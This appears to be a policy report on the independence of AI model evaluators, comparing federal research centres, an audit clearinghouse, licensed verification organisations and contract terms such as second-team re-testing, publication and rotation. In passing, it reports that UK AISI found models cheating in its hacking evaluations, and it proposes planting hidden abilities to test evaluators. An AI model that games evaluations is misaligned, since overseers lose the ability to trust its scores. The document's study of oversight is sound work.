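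FFRDCs can also pay more than the civil service, though they may not match AI companies' salaries. At those companies, people with new doctorates often earn twice the federal pay cap and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reprints Liu's memo with answers to likely objections and gives a rough budget. The programme would cost $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million in later years, and would start with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. At that volume, the later budgets work out to $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation.

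Even the lowest figure is twice CAISSI's whole budget. Liu gives two reasons for not giving CAISSI the money instead: the centre has too few staff to test enough models within 30 days, and the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The first reason is circular, because the money would pay for more staff. The pay cap is a better reason to prefer an FFRDC.

More seriously, the centres would be independent of developers but not of their client. The Pentagon sponsors them, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A centre that gets most of its income from one department has a reason not to say that the department's benchmark is poor. The Pentagon can also withdraw its support suddenly, as IDA learned when the weapons-testing office had seven days to end its contracts.

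Liu concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. That seems right. At present the NSA could keep the whole process to itself, whereas even a dependent tester would produce a written result that a congressional committee with access to secrets could compare with the director's decision.

The public would gain much less. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody outside the administration's testing framework knows who the evaluators are. The FFRDCs' reports would be classified too. GAO has also criticised FFRDCs for weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and expanding into new work. Liu answers that these are problems of governance and cost, which do not much affect a centre's technical ability. But governance is the main concern for anyone who wants to hold the centre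 accountable.

The limits on outside work may not prevent every conflict of interest. MITRE, which runs one of the four centres, has separate AI projects with NIST, so an official checking for conflicts would have to look at the parent organisation as well as the FFRDC.

The federation's other proposal is a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) at the Commerce Department. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full version might resemble Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent FFRDCs took around 18 months to set up. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so each might release nine before the centre opened. Commerce would also have to show that it had enough expertise to judge the centre's work, so it would still need something like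 CAISI.

### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between developers and their auditors. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that chose to join, and assign an auditor to each job. Gujarat adopted a similar system for its pollution audits. An agency could also let the clearinghouse choose its contractors, which would reduce the agency's influence over them.

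Because joining would be voluntary, a developer with a worrying model could stay out, and the clearinghouse would then audit mostly the companies that had least to fear. Governments could reduce this problem without a new mandate by buying AI only from audited developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement, especially in health and defence. This would have less effect on companies that sell little to governments.

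Neutral assignment also can't produce a variety of views if the field lacks one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper from November 2026, warns that many evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. A clearinghouse that picked at random from such a group could still get much the same opinion each time.

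Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that private auditors under public oversight have become more necessary because the Supreme Court has weakened independent agencies. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. If they are right, their clearinghouse would have the same weakness, because the government would oversee it directly. Political pressure on the clearinghouse could do more damage than pressure on one contract, because an auditor that lost a contract could look for another client, but one that lost its accreditation might have to close.

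The usual model for such a body is the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Congress created it after a series of accounting scandals, and in 2025 it faced a political fight over whether to dismantle it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. The board survived. The November paper suggests that an AI oversight body could sit outside government, where elections and salary caps would affect it less. It would then need to answer to someone else, and the paper proposes that a publicly accountable body approve its fund's budget and fees.

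### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body licensed to check whether an AI system meets set standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a version in which the government sets the standards and IVOs compete to do the checking. Developers opt in to earn a mark of trust and clearer legal protection.

American lawmakers have moved quickly towards this model. The position in October 2026 was as follows.

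| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | State agency approves IVOs; developers need not use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Pilot with up to five IVOs; verified companies get some help in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
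| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | State commission studies whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence for IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI licenses IVOs, which audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department licenses IVOs; large developers need an assessment every six months |

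Illinois is the only state in the table that requires developers to undergo audits. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law does not specify who approves them.

Competition among verifiers could recreate the problem with credit ratings before 2008. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Licensing would exclude incompetent verifiers, but a developer could still choose the most lenient competent one.

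The November paper, some of whose authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, proposes that developers be required to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the verifiers, comparing prices only among bids that met the technical requirements, and would rotate the work where several qualified. A developer could object to a verifier because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose its own. Verifiers would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

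The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, and neither the developers nor the original verifier could block its use. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access to the model. "Insufficient evidence" would be a formal result, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. This is the most complete of the proposals, but according to the paper, many of the bodies it relies on do not exist yet. It also needs a law that makes developers pay. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on its platforms, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

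The federal draft departs from this design by giving the licensing job to CAISI, which also tests models itself. The paper recommends against this because a licensing body that did evaluations would be judging firms that do the same work. CAISI is also small and might struggle to supervise a national industry.

The draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct, so someone harmed by an assessment could not sue the verifier for carelessness alone. A liability cap, like the one in Britain's standard terms, would also protect small organisations from ruin while still giving them some reason to be careful.

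Developers are also making their own arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. These evaluators could learn things that no outside test would reveal. But the developer still picks the evaluator, and according to the November paper, disputes over publishing findings have already begun.

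Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The company may sincerely think this is the right threshold, but it would be helping to set the standard for judging its own models.

### Rules about money and jobs

Brundage and colleagues do not choose a single way of paying auditors because they think the evidence for the alternatives is too thin. In January 2026 they called for progress on the question by the end of the year. They consider payment by insurers promising, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. That is a good reason to trust an insurer's auditor about ordinary losses, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that would cost far more than the policy covered, since the insurer would not bear most of the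 damage.

The paper recommends that auditors avoid depending on any one client, whoever pays for the audits. In other fields, a client's share of a firm's annual fees usually raises concern at 10% or 15%. Even if all its clients pay equal fees, a firm needs at least ten to stay within a 10% limit and at least seven to stay within a 15% limit. Because there are few frontier developers, the paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could find other customers. Finding other customers might create new conflicts if the work included advising the developers they audit, so the paper also calls for a strict separation between auditing and consulting.

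Taken literally, the rule would apply to governments too. A non-profit that gets half its income from CAISSI depends on one client just as much as a firm that gets half from OpenAI. FFRDCs would fail it badly, because they avoid developers' influence by working mainly for one sponsor. A government therefore has to decide which dependence worries it more. It might let an evaluator that relies on public money test a company's model, but it should probably look for one that doesn't when it wants its own benchmark checked.

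The paper's other rules concern individuals. Lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose theirs. Long cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors could exclude much of the field, because METR has about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. So the paper would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties.

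A firm could get round this by putting an independent person's name on work that a former employee did. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. A signature gives a committee someone to question, though it doesn't prove that the signer understood the work.

They also want public registers of auditors' interests, which would go further than AEF-1 because readers could see an auditor's ties across many jobs. Registers are cheap and would help an agency avoid hiring two evaluators with the same backers. Registers work best with a rule about what an agency must do when it finds a conflict, since it could otherwise hire the firm anyway.

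### Terms for the next contract

Most of these proposals need new laws, new institutions or a lot of money. But an agency could improve its next contract by having a second team repeat some of the tests, requiring publication and rotating its suppliers.

The second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests, the share that back-checkers repeated in Gujarat. If the team always notices a slanted result when it repeats the test, a firm that slants one result has a 20% chance of being caught. The chance rises to about 36% (1 − 0.8²) for two slanted results and about 67% for five. In the earlier example, a firm that could lose only its renewal was better off being honest if the chance of detection was above one in three. A 20% sample would be just enough to deter that firm from slanting two results, but not from slanting a single important one. The agency should therefore always repeat the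 tests on which its decision depends.

When a second team checks an assessment, it should repeat some tests at the original computing limit, to check the score, and some at a higher limit, to see whether the model could do more. UK AISI found that AI agents score differently when evaluators let them use more computing, so repeating a test only under the original conditions won't show whether the first team stopped too early.

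The second team should also read the original transcripts. UK AISI found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and a score alone may not show whether a model solved a task or found a way round it. The contract would have to require the first team to keep its logs and hand them over, as Liu's memo does for FFRDCs. Tech Policy Press likewise recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks important work.

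Doing a fifth more testing would not necessarily raise the total cost by a fifth, because the second team can use the tests that the first team built. Finding the time may be harder, because the two teams would have to work almost simultaneously to meet the executive order's 30-day window. An agency could use its own staff as the second team, and the practice would make them better at supervising contractors.

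The second term should be a duty to publish rather than a right. A firm that hopes for another contract may never use its right to publish if doing so would annoy its client. The contract could set a date, perhaps 90 days after the report, when both the agency and the contractor must release an agreed minimum: which model the contractor tested, who paid, what baseline it used, what it found and what it could not test. The agency could add comments but not change the conclusions. In Britain, the contract would also need an exception to the standard terms that let the government dismiss a supplier for embarrassing it.

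Agencies could delay or withhold details they consider dangerous to publish, provided that they gave written reasons and sent the full report to a legislative committee with access to classified information. The November paper has a similar system, with full reports for the oversight body and a short statement for the public. The contract should explicitly name the public as a recipient, because a legal duty to report to Congress hasn't kept the reports of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in public view.

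Publication matters most when the contractor runs the tests or interprets the results. A firm that only writes questions for CAISSI could publish its method and a few sample questions, but releasing the rest would spoil the test.

The third term, rotation, would keep a firm from expecting the next contract as a reward for pleasing the agency. It is easy to arrange for hacking tests, where Britain has many bidders. For chemistry and biology, CAISSI has announced only two contractors, and excluding one for three years would waste much of what that firm had learned. The two could swap roles instead. SecureBio might do the main assessment of one model while Signature Science repeated a sample of it, and then they would switch for the next model.

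Two firms that regularly check each other may become lenient. CAISSI could discourage this by occasionally checking both firms itself, or by planting a hidden ability in a model to see whether they find it. The November paper recommends similar tests, in which evaluators can't tell simulated cases from their ordinary work.

### The options compared

The arrangement in the last row of this table is the only one an agency could adopt mostly on its own authority and with its existing suppliers.

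| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who checks | Who publishes | Cost in skill and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's own staff | Officials | Taxpayers | Congress, with limited expertise | CAISSI, which has halted its reports | Small budget and capped pay |
| UK AISI's own staff | Officials | Taxpayers | Parliament, and reviewers the institute hires | UK AISI, fairly often | £66m a year; employs many of the scarce specialists |
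| FFRDCs | The Pentagon, in Liu's plan | Taxpayers | The Pentagon and the NSA | Nobody, because the reports are classified | $30m–75m in the first year; 18 months to create a new centre |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | Depends on its rules | A new body, and enough auditors to choose from |
| IVOs in an open market | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The licensing body | Depends on the law | Quick to start, but developers can shop for leniency |
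| IVOs with a common fund | A separate fund administrator | Developers, by law | The oversight body, and a second panel in disputes | The public gets a short statement | Several new institutions |
| Auditors under Brundage and colleagues' rules | The client, on standard terms | Not settled | An "auditor of auditors" | Summaries or redacted reports | Some experienced people cannot lead audits |
| Contractors with the three extra terms | The agency, by rotation | The agency | A second team | Agency and contractor, on a fixed date | About a fifth more testing, and two capable teams |
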